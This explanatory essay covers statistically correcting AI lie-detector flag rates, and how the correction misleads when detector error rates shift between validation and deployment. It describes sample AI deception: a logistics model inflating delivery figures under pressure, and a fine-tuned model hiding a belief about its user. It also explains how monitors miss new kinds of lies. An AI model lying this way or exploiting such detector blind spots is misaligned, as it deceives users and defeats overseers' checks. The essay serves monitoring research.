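# When corrected estimates of how often an AI lies fail because the detector's error rates have changed

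## Estimating how often a system lies from an imperfect detector

A lie detector for a language model is a program that flags the model's responses when it classifies them as lies. Developers can use it to pick out single responses for a closer look, or to estimate what share of all the model's responses to users are lies. Estimating that share is like estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. The share of people who test positive is not the share who are ill, because the test misses some ill people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. A standard formula corrects for both kinds of error, provided that the test's error rates are the same in the survey as in the study that measured them. This condition is hard to meet for AI lie detectors.

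### Terms

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. This definition does not require an intention to deceive, as everyday usage normally does. A model that repeats an error from its training data is not lying under this definition if it believes the error to be true.

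Most detectors are probes or judges. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A judge is a language model that reads another model's response, sometimes along with its written reasoning, and labels the response.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a typical probe in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. It takes the activations from the network's middle layer at the end of the response and turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and flags every response that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest responses. Researchers often summarise a detector across all thresholds by its AUROC, the probability that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest response, where 0.5 is chance.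 But estimating how often a model lies requires the error rates at the threshold in use, which the AUROC does not provide.

Deployment means the model's ordinary use, where nobody has labelled the responses. The prevalence, π, is the unknown true share of deployed responses that are lies. The flag rate, q, is the share of deployed responses that the detector flags, which anyone running the detector can count. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of lies that the detector flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of honest responses that it does not flag, so 1 − Sp is the false positive rate. Researchers measure sensitivity and specificity before deployment on a validation set of labelled responses.

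### The correction

Flags come from lies and from honest responses. Lies make up a share π of the traffic and the detector flags a share Se of them. Honest responses make up the remaining 1 − π, and the detector wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those. So

q = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives

q = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp),

and solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

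This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which takes its name from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*.

If a model lies in 2% of its responses, 200 out of 10,000 responses are lies. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 180 of them. If its specificity is 0.99, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 honest responses. The flag rate is therefore 278 out of 10,000, or 2.78%, which overstates the true rate by more than a third. The correction gives (0.0278 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0178 / 0.89 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

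The raw flag rate can also be too low. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the lying rate at which the bias changes direction. For this detector, that rate is about 9.1%. If the model lied more often than that, missed lies would outnumber false alarms and the flag rate would be too low.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J (Fiedler 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). It is a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, and here it is 0.89. At J = 0 the detector flags lies and honest responses equally often, so the flag rate is the same whatever the prevalence, and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also return impossible values. With this detector the flag rate should fall between 1% (no lies) and 90% (all lies), and a flag rate below 1% produces a negative prevalence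 estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that checks AI agents handling transactions, reports an extreme case in which the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With q = 0, the correction can only return zero or less.

All of this treats Se and Sp as known exactly. In practice they are estimates from a finite validation set, and dividing by J magnifies whatever error they carry. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, give the variance of the corrected estimate as

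[q(1 − q)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / J²,

where n is the number of deployed responses, m the number of lies in the validation set and r the number of honest responses in it. Suppose that the 2% example rests on 10,000 deployed responses and a validation set of 500 lies and 500 honest responses. The standard error is then about half a percentage point, and nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the specificity term, because almost all the traffic is honest.

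The tutorial's own example is much worse. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. One more false positive among those 32 people would have made the estimate negative.

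### From disease surveys to AI judges

The idea is older than the 1978 paper. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, traces solutions back to Gart and Buck in 1966. Machine learning researchers later took up the same problem under the name "quantification". *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016) attributes the name to a series of papers by Forman, who saw the need for quantification at HP, which wanted to use its log data to track how common various support issues were. Forman's method, "adjusted classify and count", takes the share of items that a classifier marks as positive, subtracts the false positive rate, and divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) derives it in the same way as above. Since the true positive rate is Se and the false positive rate is 1 − Sp, this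 is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, arrived at a version for any number of classes, and learned of the epidemiological precedents only after submitting their paper.

Researchers have recently used the formula to correct for errors by AI judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers by people and by AI systems, with GPT-5.4 judging whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. At those error rates, the formula lowers a raw figure of 6% to 3.3% but barely changes a raw figure of 20%. This is consistent with the study's results, in which the correction mattered most for pairs of reviewers that included a human. Those pairs had raw agreement rates of about 5 to 8%.

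Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The raw verdicts of a GPT-4.1-mini judge gave biased win rates for all six models they studied, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that other estimators can get more precision out of the same labels. Lee and colleagues tested the correction under favourable conditions, because they split one pool of human-labelled comparisons at random, used a tenth of it to measure the judge's errors, and tested on the rest. The judge's error rates were therefore the same in both parts, apart from chance. A developer who validates a lie detector on one collection of responses and then runs it on another has no guarantee that its error rates will stay the same.

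### What has to stay the same

The correction uses the detector's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from the validation set, so it assumes that they equal the sensitivity (Se′) and specificity (Sp′) in deployment. This means that P(flag given lie) and P(flag given honest) must each be the same in validation and in deployment. Edwards and colleagues call error rates with this property "transportable".

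The prevalence does not have to be the same. This is useful, because lies are rare in ordinary traffic and researchers usually build validation sets with plenty of them. Here is the example detector on a validation set of half lies, next to the deployment figures from before:

| | Validation set | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lies | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged lies | 450 | 180 |
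| Flagged honest responses | 5 | 98 |
| Flag rate | 45.5% | 2.78% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98.9% | 64.7% |
| Corrected estimate of prevalence | 50% | 2% |

The correction gives the right answer in both columns, but the share of flags that are correct changes. A flag on the validation set is almost certain to be correct. In deployment, more than a third of flags are on honest responses, even though the detector is the same, because honest responses are much more common there.

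It is easy to carry over the wrong percentages from the validation set, where 98.9% of flagged responses and 9.2% of unflagged ones (50 out of 545) are lies. Applying those two percentages to the deployed traffic would give an estimated lying rate of 11.7%, almost six times the true rate. Lee and colleagues show the same problem by simulation. They held the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied it in the labelled data from 25% to 75%, with the judge's error rates fixed. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while three alternatives that also used the labelled data became biased.

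Statisticians call this kind of change prior probability shift, or label shift. Tasche defines it formally as a change in prevalence between two datasets where the distribution of an item's features, given its class, stays the same. For lie detection, the lies in deployment would have to be like a random draw from the same population as the validation lies, and likewise for the honest responses. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier then keeps its error rates, because its outputs depend only on the features. The correction needs only the error rates to stay the same, so deployed lies could differ from validation lies in length or subject as long as the detector flagged the same share of them.

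### Is "lie" one condition?

The assumption is reasonable for many medical tests. Lipton and colleagues imagine a program that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It marks 0.1% of patients as positive in August and 5% in January. More people have pneumonia in January, but it may well look the same on an X-ray as it did in August, because the disease causes the signs and has not changed. A fixed test for a single condition should therefore keep missing about the same share of cases.

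An AI lie detector's error rates can change even when its weights and threshold stay fixed. Fiedler had one judge, Mistral Large, mark two models' answers to the same set of biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, so it could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from the incorrect ones.

Lies may be less like pneumonia than like spam, Tasche's example of data that change over time. Both the amount of spam and its content vary from week to week, and a filter built on last week's spam can do worse on this week's. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a reason to expect something similar for deception. They distinguish conditioned responses, such as those of a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, from deception that depends on expectations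 about what the other party will believe, such as a poker player's bluff. The two may have little in common inside a model, so a detector that caught every case of the second kind might miss the first kind entirely.

Research on lie detectors works with three kinds of lie, which differ in how the lie comes about.

An instructed lie is a lie that a model tells because a prompt told it to. Cooney and colleagues take trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then add a prompt that tells it to lie. The wrong answers it then gives are instructed lies.

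A spontaneous lie is one the model tells without such an instruction. In one scenario from Hollinsworth and colleagues, a model plays a logistics system that supplies food to refugee shelters, and it is told in its prompt that recent deliveries held only 60% of the promised supplies. When asked for an update, the model reports that it is meeting 82% of its commitments. It also mentions the shortfall further down, so the lie is fairly subtle. A spontaneous lie can still be told under pressure. In this scenario, the model is also told that management got rid of an earlier AI system for underdelivering.

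A trained-in lie is one that researchers have fine-tuned a model to tell, meaning they trained an existing model further until it told the lie. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user is a woman and to hide that belief. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model uses feminine forms. But when the user asks directly whether the model thinks they are male or female, it replies that it has no information about their gender.

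Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, points out that much of the existing work uses instructed deception, whereas a deployed model that deceives does so without an instruction. There are exceptions, since a company could tell its chatbot to mislead customers, but those are probably not the lies a developer most needs to detect. A validation set of instructed lies measures Se for instructed lies. If the lies in deployment are mostly spontaneous, the correction needs Se′ for spontaneous lies, which differs from Se unless the detector catches both kinds equally often.

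## How a changed error rate distorts the corrected estimate

Suppose a developer measures a detector's sensitivity and specificity as Se and Sp, but in deployment they are Se′ and Sp′. The developer has no labels in deployment and can't measure the new values, so the correction still uses Se and Sp. The size of the resulting error can be derived with the same algebra as the correction.

### The bias formula

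The flag rate depends on how the detector behaves in deployment:

q = π·Se′ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp′).

Putting this flag rate into the correction, with the old Se and Sp, gives the estimate, written π̂:

π̂ = [π·Se′ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp′) − (1 − Sp)] / J.

With unchanged error rates, the same expression would have given the true prevalence:

π = [π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) − (1 − Sp)] / J.

Subtracting π from π̂ gives the bias:

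π̂ − π = [π(Se′ − Se) + (1 − π)(Sp − Sp′)] / J.

If only the sensitivity changes, the estimate is the true prevalence multiplied by a constant, (Se′ + Sp − 1)/J. The detector in the running example has Se = 0.90, Sp = 0.99 and J = 0.89. If its sensitivity falls to 0.09, the constant is 0.08/0.89, or about 9%. A true lying rate of 2% is then estimated as 0.18%, and a true rate of 20% as 1.8%.

When lies are rare, a loss of specificity raises the corrected estimate by a nearly constant amount, because almost all responses are honest. If specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the estimate rises by 2.2 percentage points when the model lies in 2% of responses, and by 2.0 points when it lies in 10%. With the same fall, a model that never lies would get an estimated lying rate of 2.2%. When the model lies in 2% of responses, a one-point loss of specificity changes the estimate 49 times as much as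 a one-point loss of sensitivity.

Dividing by J magnifies both effects, though only slightly at J = 0.89. If the detector had a J of 0.2 on the validation set, the same two-point loss of specificity would add almost 10 points to the estimate.

### The running example with changed error rates

In every row of this table, the model lies in 2% of its responses, and the developer corrects the estimate using Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.99.

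| Se′ | Sp′ | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.78% | 2.0% |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.16% | 0.18% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 4.74% | 4.2% |
| 0.09 | 0.97 | 3.12% | 2.4% |
| 0.09 | 0.995 | 0.67% | −0.37%, cut to 0 |

The value 0.09 was measured on a probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe flagged 9% of the model's spontaneous lies. The changed specificities are only illustrative.

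If only the sensitivity changes, to Se′ = 0.09, the detector catches 18 of the 200 lies in 10,000 responses and wrongly flags 98 honest responses. The correction subtracts 100 expected false alarms from the 116 flags, leaving 16. The raw flag rate of 1.16% is below the true 2%, but it is closer than the corrected estimate of 0.18%.

When both error rates get worse, the estimate of 2.4% looks accurate only because the extra false alarms happen to offset the missed lies. The estimate would barely change if the model lied more or less often. It would be 2.2% if the model stopped lying altogether and 2.9% if it lied in 10% of responses.

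In the last row the specificity has improved, and the estimate comes out negative. Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does whenever the flag rate is below 1 − Sp. This hides a possible problem, because an impossible estimate can mean that the validation data do not carry over to the population under study, as Edwards and colleagues point out. In this example, the negative estimate would be only weak evidence of that problem. A validation set with 500 honest responses would contain only about five false positives, so a developer could reasonably attribute the gap between an expected 1% and an observed 0.67% to chance.

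The estimate can also move in the wrong direction. If Se′ falls below 1 − Sp′, the detector flags a larger share of honest responses than of lies, so the expected number of flags falls as lies replace honest responses. Suppose Se′ is 0.02, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found for spontaneous lies from a 70-billion-parameter model, and Sp′ is 0.97. If the model's lying rate rises from 2% to 20%, the flag rate falls from 2.98% to 2.80% and the corrected estimate falls from 2.2% to 2.0%. Edwards and colleagues show that the formula still works for a detector that is worse than chance, but only with the detector's actual error rates. Here the formula uses a J of 0.89, when the actual value is −0.01.

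### When correcting is worse than not correcting

The crossover that Lee and colleagues derived, (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), is 9.1% for the example detector. It is also the flag rate at which the correction changes nothing. Below it, the correction always lowers the estimate, whatever the true prevalence. So if the flag rate is below 9.1% and already lower than the true prevalence, the correction moves the estimate further from the truth.

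In the example, the 98 false alarms offset missed lies, so the raw flag rate is too low only when the detector misses more than 98 of the 200 lies, which means a sensitivity below 0.51. At exactly 0.51, the raw flag rate is the correct 2%, and the correction lowers it to 1.1%. The raw rate is closer to the truth than the corrected one once the sensitivity falls below about 0.72, so the correction can be harmful even when the detector still catches seven in ten lies.

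When only specificity falls, the flag rate rises. The correction lowers it towards the true rate, but not far enough. In the example, correcting is still better than not correcting until Sp′ falls below about 0.93. Below that, the flag rate exceeds 9.1%, and the correction raises a figure that is already too high.

Noise can also make the corrected estimate worse than the raw one, even when the error rates have not changed. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, which found that correction can increase the mean squared error.

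### A model update that seems to reduce lying

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model lies less than the old one. Suppose the old version lies in 2% of responses and the detector catches 90% of those lies. The new version lies just as often, but half of its lies are of a kind that the detector catches only 9% of the time. The detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 49.5%, the flag rate falls from 2.78% to 1.97%, and the corrected estimate falls from 2% to 1.1%. A version that really lied in 1.1% of responses would have produced the same flag rate at the old sensitivity. Even if the new version lied in 3% of responses, the estimate would be 1.6%, which is still lower than the old version's 2%.

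OpenAI reported a fall of this kind for GPT-5. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI's monitor of the models' written reasoning flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 as deceptive and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. AEI gives a single sensitivity for the monitor, 84%, rather than one for each model. If false alarms made up the same share of flags for both models, the monitor's sensitivity would have had to fall from 84% to about 37% to account for the whole difference. That would be a very large drop, so at least part of the improvement is probably real, though a smaller drop could account for some of it.

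*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured what happens when developers correct a new version's score with the old version's error rates. The study used 20 pairs of coding agents, each an older and a newer version, on 250 real software issues. Three AI judges decided from the code alone whether each agent had solved an issue, and the project's tests showed whether it had. Across the 60 combinations of pair and judge, the change in success rate estimated from the raw verdicts was off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting with the old version's error rates increased the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 cases.

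Li's algebra shows why the distortion is worst in close comparisons. Let δ be the numerator of the bias formula. If the old and new versions are about equally good, the raw comparison is off by about δ, because any error the judge makes equally on both versions cancels out. The corrected comparison is off by δ/J, which is always larger for an imperfect judge. The three judges had median J values of 0.19 to 0.38 on these pairs, so dividing by J multiplied the error by roughly three to five.

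Noise in the estimated error rates caused some of the added error. To separate its effect from that of changing error rates, Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the version. Correction made the average error about 1.7 times as large for the simulated judges and 5.2 times as large for the real ones. Among the real judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted from 7.5% to 95% of failed patches, depending on the agent. All three judges were more likely to accept failed patches from stronger agents.

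These judges were checking whether code worked, and the agents all came from one family, so the size of the effect may be different in lie detection. Its direction is still worrying for anyone who validates a detector on one version of a model and reuses the error rates for the next.

Running the detector again on the old validation set would not reveal the problem. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled items to check whether a judge has changed, and it detected a silent change of judge model in all 60 test runs. But because the items are fixed, the outputs of a new version of the AI cannot affect the result. A lie detector could score the same as before on the old lies while missing most of the lies the new version tells.

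### Why the confidence interval gives no warning

The usual confidence interval accounts for only sampling error. Every term in the variance formula shrinks as the samples grow, and none contains the difference between Se and Se′ or between Sp and Sp′.

When sensitivity has fallen to 0.09 and the estimate is 0.18%, the sample sizes from the original example again give a standard error of about half a percentage point. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.2%, which excludes the true value of 2%. With a hundred times as much data in every sample, the interval runs from 0.08% to 0.28%. The extra data would make the developer more confident in an estimate that is too low by a factor of eleven.

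Resampling methods have the same limitation if they draw on the same validation data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples papers and redraws the judge's sensitivity and specificity around the values from 164 labelled pairs. This accounts for how much those values might differ in another sample of the same kind, but not for how they might change with a different kind of pair. The study explicitly assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

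Good results in simulations also do not show that a correction works when error rates change. Lee and colleagues found that their intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but their simulated judge had the same error rates in the labelled and unlabelled data. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) reports similarly good coverage in most practical settings, but assumes that the people in the validation study are random samples of those who have and have not been infected. It gives hospital patients as an example of how this assumption could fail, because they tend to have had more severe disease than other infected people.

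### Fiedler's test with borrowed error rates

Fiedler studied the same problem in the evaluation of AI models' answers. A company has labelled one model's answers and measured how often its AI judge makes mistakes on them. To estimate another model's accuracy without labelling more answers, it reuses those error rates. In the bias formula, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the labelled model's answers, and Se′ and Sp′ are the values on the new model's answers. Because the judge is detecting correct answers, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and π is the new model's accuracy.

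Fiedler first simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five percentage points. In one set of simulations, the judge's J differed by 0.05 between the models, and Fiedler varied the judge's overall quality. Even with a moderately good judge, intervals based on borrowed error rates contained the true difference less often than they should. In another set, J was 0.3 for one model and Fiedler gradually raised it for the other. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

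The test on real data used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. Qwen 2.5 7B was the model with labels, and Gemma 3 12B was the new model. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, classified each model's reasoning by whether it led to the correct answer, with the final answer letter removed. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest to test the estimates against the true accuracy, which came from the answer key.

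The results for Gemma 3 were:

| Subject | Judge | True accuracy | Raw judge | Corrected with Qwen's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.766 | 0.699 | 0.244 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.766 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.738 | 0.776 | 0.668 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.334 | 0.723 | 0.351 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.334 | 0.480 | 0.238 |
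| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.393 | 0.476 | 0.610 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.391 | 0.242 | 0.367 |

Correction moved the estimate further from the truth in five of the eight cases and closer in the three where the raw figure was most wrong. The near-perfect result for Mistral Large in law was due in large part to luck, because correcting with Gemma 3's own error rates gave 0.019. The judge's J was only 0.14 there, so small errors in the measured rates greatly changed the corrected estimate.

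The biology result with Mistral Large is the most extreme. On Qwen's answers, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.988 and a specificity of 0.395, so it accepted about 60% of wrong answers. If the same were true for Gemma 3, a model with no correct answers at all would still get a raw score of about 0.60, and the observed 0.699 would be only slightly better than that. The correction gives

(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.988 + 0.395 − 1) ≈ 0.245,

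which matches Fiedler's 0.244 apart from rounding. But the judge accepted only 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers. Its raw score was low because the judge rejected so many correct answers, and the correction treated that as evidence of wrong ones.

The bias formula accounts for most of the error. Gemma 3's sensitivity was lower than Qwen's by 0.242 and its specificity was lower by 0.047, so the predicted bias is

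[0.766 × (−0.242) + 0.234 × 0.047] / 0.382 ≈ −0.46.

The actual error was −0.52. The rest is consistent with chance errors in the measured rates, since even Qwen's own corrected estimate was 0.14 too low. The 95% interval for Gemma 3 ran from 0 to 0.444, well below the true value of 0.766.

Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and the correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the specificity cancels and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. If the raw difference favors the wrong model, the correction can therefore enlarge it but never reverse it. The same would happen to a developer who used one set of error rates to compare how often two models lie.

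Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. A different method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the share of correct answers in a labelled sample from the model in question and uses the judge only to refine that figure. With the same total number of labels as the borrowed correction, it put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points. The direction was right, but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, narrowly missed the true difference.

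### The proposed diagnostics and their limits

Fiedler recommends checking J, and the difference in J between models (ΔJ), before trusting a corrected estimate. A low J means the correction will be unstable. A ΔJ far from zero means one model's error rates should not be used for the other. Both checks would have shown a problem in biology, where Mistral Large's J for Gemma 3 was close to zero and ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

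The diagnostics would not have shown a problem in maths. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was above 0.6 for both models, and ΔJ was only −0.03, with an interval that included zero. The models' true accuracies were almost identical, yet the correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signs and does not take a good result on them as a guarantee that the correction is reliable.

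The corrected estimate can also be biased when ΔJ is exactly zero. Suppose the example detector's sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.92 while its specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97. J stays at 0.89, but the estimate for a model that lies in 2% of responses rises to 4.2%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the drop in specificity, which matters most when lies are rare.

Measuring ΔJ also takes labelled answers from the new model, which the developer hoped to avoid collecting. Even with these answers, Fiedler warns, the diagnostics would miss a mismatch between the responses used to measure the error rates and those the same model gives later. For example, a developer who tests a lie detector only on lies the model was instructed to tell could find a high J on every version, and a ΔJ near zero, while the detector missed most of the lies those versions told spontaneously.

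## Why sensitivity depends on the kind of lie

A single figure for sensitivity is an average over every kind of lie in the validation set:

Se = Σ wₖ·Seₖ,

where wₖ is the share of the lies that belong to kind k, and Seₖ is the share of those lies that the detector flags. Suppose a validation set has 450 instructed lies and 50 spontaneous ones, and the detector flags 90% of the instructed lies and 9% of the spontaneous ones. Its sensitivity on the whole set is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.82. If nine in ten of the lies in deployment are spontaneous, its sensitivity there is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.17, even though it is just as good at catching each kind as before.

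Sensitivity can also change because the detector gets better or worse at catching a particular kind of lie. With primes for the deployment values, the total change is

Se′ − Se = Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)·Seₖ + Σ w′ₖ·(Se′ₖ − Seₖ).

The left-hand sum is the effect of a different mix of lies, and the right-hand sum is the effect of differences in how often the detector catches each kind.

A developer who knows the deployment mix can account for it by reweighting, which means averaging the old sensitivities with the new weights. In the example, this gives a sensitivity of 0.17. With a true prevalence of 2% and a specificity of 0.99, the correction then returns 2%, whereas the original sensitivity of 0.82 would give 0.4%. However, the reweighted estimate is much noisier, because the correction now divides by a J of 0.16 instead of 0.81. With 10,000 deployed responses and 500 honest responses in the validation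 set, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence.

Reweighting also requires information the developer may not have. Nobody has labelled the deployed responses, so the developer has to estimate the mix of the two kinds of lie from another source. And if the validation set contains only instructed lies, the developer can't use it to estimate the detector's sensitivity to spontaneous lies.

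Reweighting can't correct for a change in the detector's sensitivity to one kind of lie. If a new version of the model tells spontaneous lies that are harder to spot, and the detector now catches 3% of them instead of 9%, the weights may be right but the sensitivity for spontaneous lies is out of date. Whether reweighting can help depends on how finely the developer divides up the lies. Perhaps the detector catches blatant lies and half-truths as well as it did before, but the new version's spontaneous lies include fewer blatant ones and more half-truths. A developer who had measured sensitivity separately for the two could then reweight, but this requires guessing in advance which distinctions will matter.

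### A model of the detector's scores

A simple model shows how a detector can catch most lies of one kind and miss most lies of another. In the model, the detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for honest responses, 3.6 for instructed lies and 1.0 for spontaneous lies. The threshold is 2.33. These numbers reproduce the error rates in the running example and are not measurements of a real detector.

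Only 1% of honest responses score above the threshold of 2.33, so the specificity is 0.99. The detector catches 90% of instructed lies, which score 1.27 above the threshold on average, but only 9% of spontaneous lies, which score 1.33 below it on average. The specificity is the same in both cases because the honest responses are the same.

The difference looks smaller when measured by AUROC, which is 0.99 for instructed lies and 0.76 for spontaneous ones, still well above chance. But at this threshold the detector flags only responses that score higher than 99% of honest ones, and few spontaneous lies do.

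Lowering the threshold catches more spontaneous lies. The last column of this table shows the corrected estimate when the true prevalence is 2%, all the lies are spontaneous, and the developer uses the sensitivity for instructed lies.

| Threshold | Specificity | Sensitivity, instructed | Sensitivity, spontaneous | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.18% |
| 1.64 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.46% |
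| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.82% |
| −0.28 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.5% |

A lower threshold makes the estimate less biased, but to catch 90% of the spontaneous lies, the detector would have to flag 61% of honest responses. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to changes in honest responses' scores, because more of those scores are near the threshold. If honest responses scored just 0.1 higher in deployment than in validation, the corrected estimate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points at a threshold of 2.33 and by about 3 points at a threshold of 1.00.

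### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have long known about this problem. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Researchers now call this the spectrum effect. Early evaluations tend to use patients who clearly have the disease, while doctors later use the test on people with earlier or milder cases. *Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and bayes' theorem* (1997) reports on a single group of 295 patients with suspected coronary artery disease. The sensitivity of an exercise test varied substantially between subgroups of the 207 who had the disease.

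Brenner and Gefeller (1997), in *Variation of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and predictive values with disease prevalence*, explain why sensitivity should be expected to change with prevalence when a disease is defined by a cut-off on a continuous trait, as high blood pressure is. A test that measures the trait with some error mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. The distribution of the trait determines both how many people are above the cut-off and how many of them are only just above it, so prevalence and sensitivity change together.

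For example, a test might measure a normally distributed trait with an error whose standard deviation is half the trait's. If the average person is at the cut-off for a disease, half the population has the disease, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. In a population whose average is two standard deviations lower, 2.3% have the disease, and the same test has a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 98%. Correcting the second population's results with the first population's error rates would give a prevalence of −16%.

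The correction assumes that the prevalence of lies changes but the detector's error rates don't. If lying is a matter of degree, for instance because a model can be more or less confident that a statement is false, training that makes lies rarer could also make a larger share of the remaining lies borderline. The detector would then catch a smaller share of the lies, and the corrected estimate would exaggerate the improvement.

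### Lies people choose to tell

Psychologists have been arguing for decades about whether laboratory lies resemble real ones. In most of their experiments, according to Hartwig and Bond's *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), researchers randomly assign participants, typically students, to lie or tell the truth. The great advantage of this method is that the researchers know who is lying. But ten Brinke and Porter complain in *Cry Me a River* that the lies are mostly inconsequential and told by people with little motivation to succeed.

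Few experiments have compared instructed lies directly with chosen ones. Feeley and deTurck (1998), in *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication*, studied students who had cheated on an anagram task and then had to explain their high scores to an interviewer. An experimenter told some students to hide the cheating. The others got no instructions about how to answer, so those who lied had chosen to. Four coders analysed videotapes of the interviews. The students who had chosen to lie made fewer speech errors, hesitated less, looked at the interviewer less and referred less often to other people than those told to hide the cheating.

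These results suggest that a detector that flagged people for stumbling over their words would catch a smaller share of the chosen lies than of the instructed ones. A detector that flagged people for avoiding eye contact might do the opposite. The study compared behaviours rather than error rates, so we can't tell from it how large either effect would be. Part of the difference may also come from who lied, since people who are bad at lying may choose not to lie unless they are instructed to.

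An earlier experiment by Feeley, *Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception*, seems to suggest the opposite. Feeley randomly selected participants to tell the truth, an instructed lie or an uninstructed one. Participants reported no differences in how nervous they were, how involved they were or how hard they tried to manage the impression they made. Interviewers noticed no differences in behaviour either. Feeley took this as support for using instructed lies in research.

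However, the interviewers also failed to notice any difference between lies and truths, which is not surprising, since people are poor lie detectors. Hartwig and Bond cite an average accuracy of about 54%, which gives a J of 0.08 when there are equal numbers of lies and truths. A measure that barely separates either kind of lie from the truth can't show whether a better detector would catch both kinds equally often.

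### Motivation and guilt

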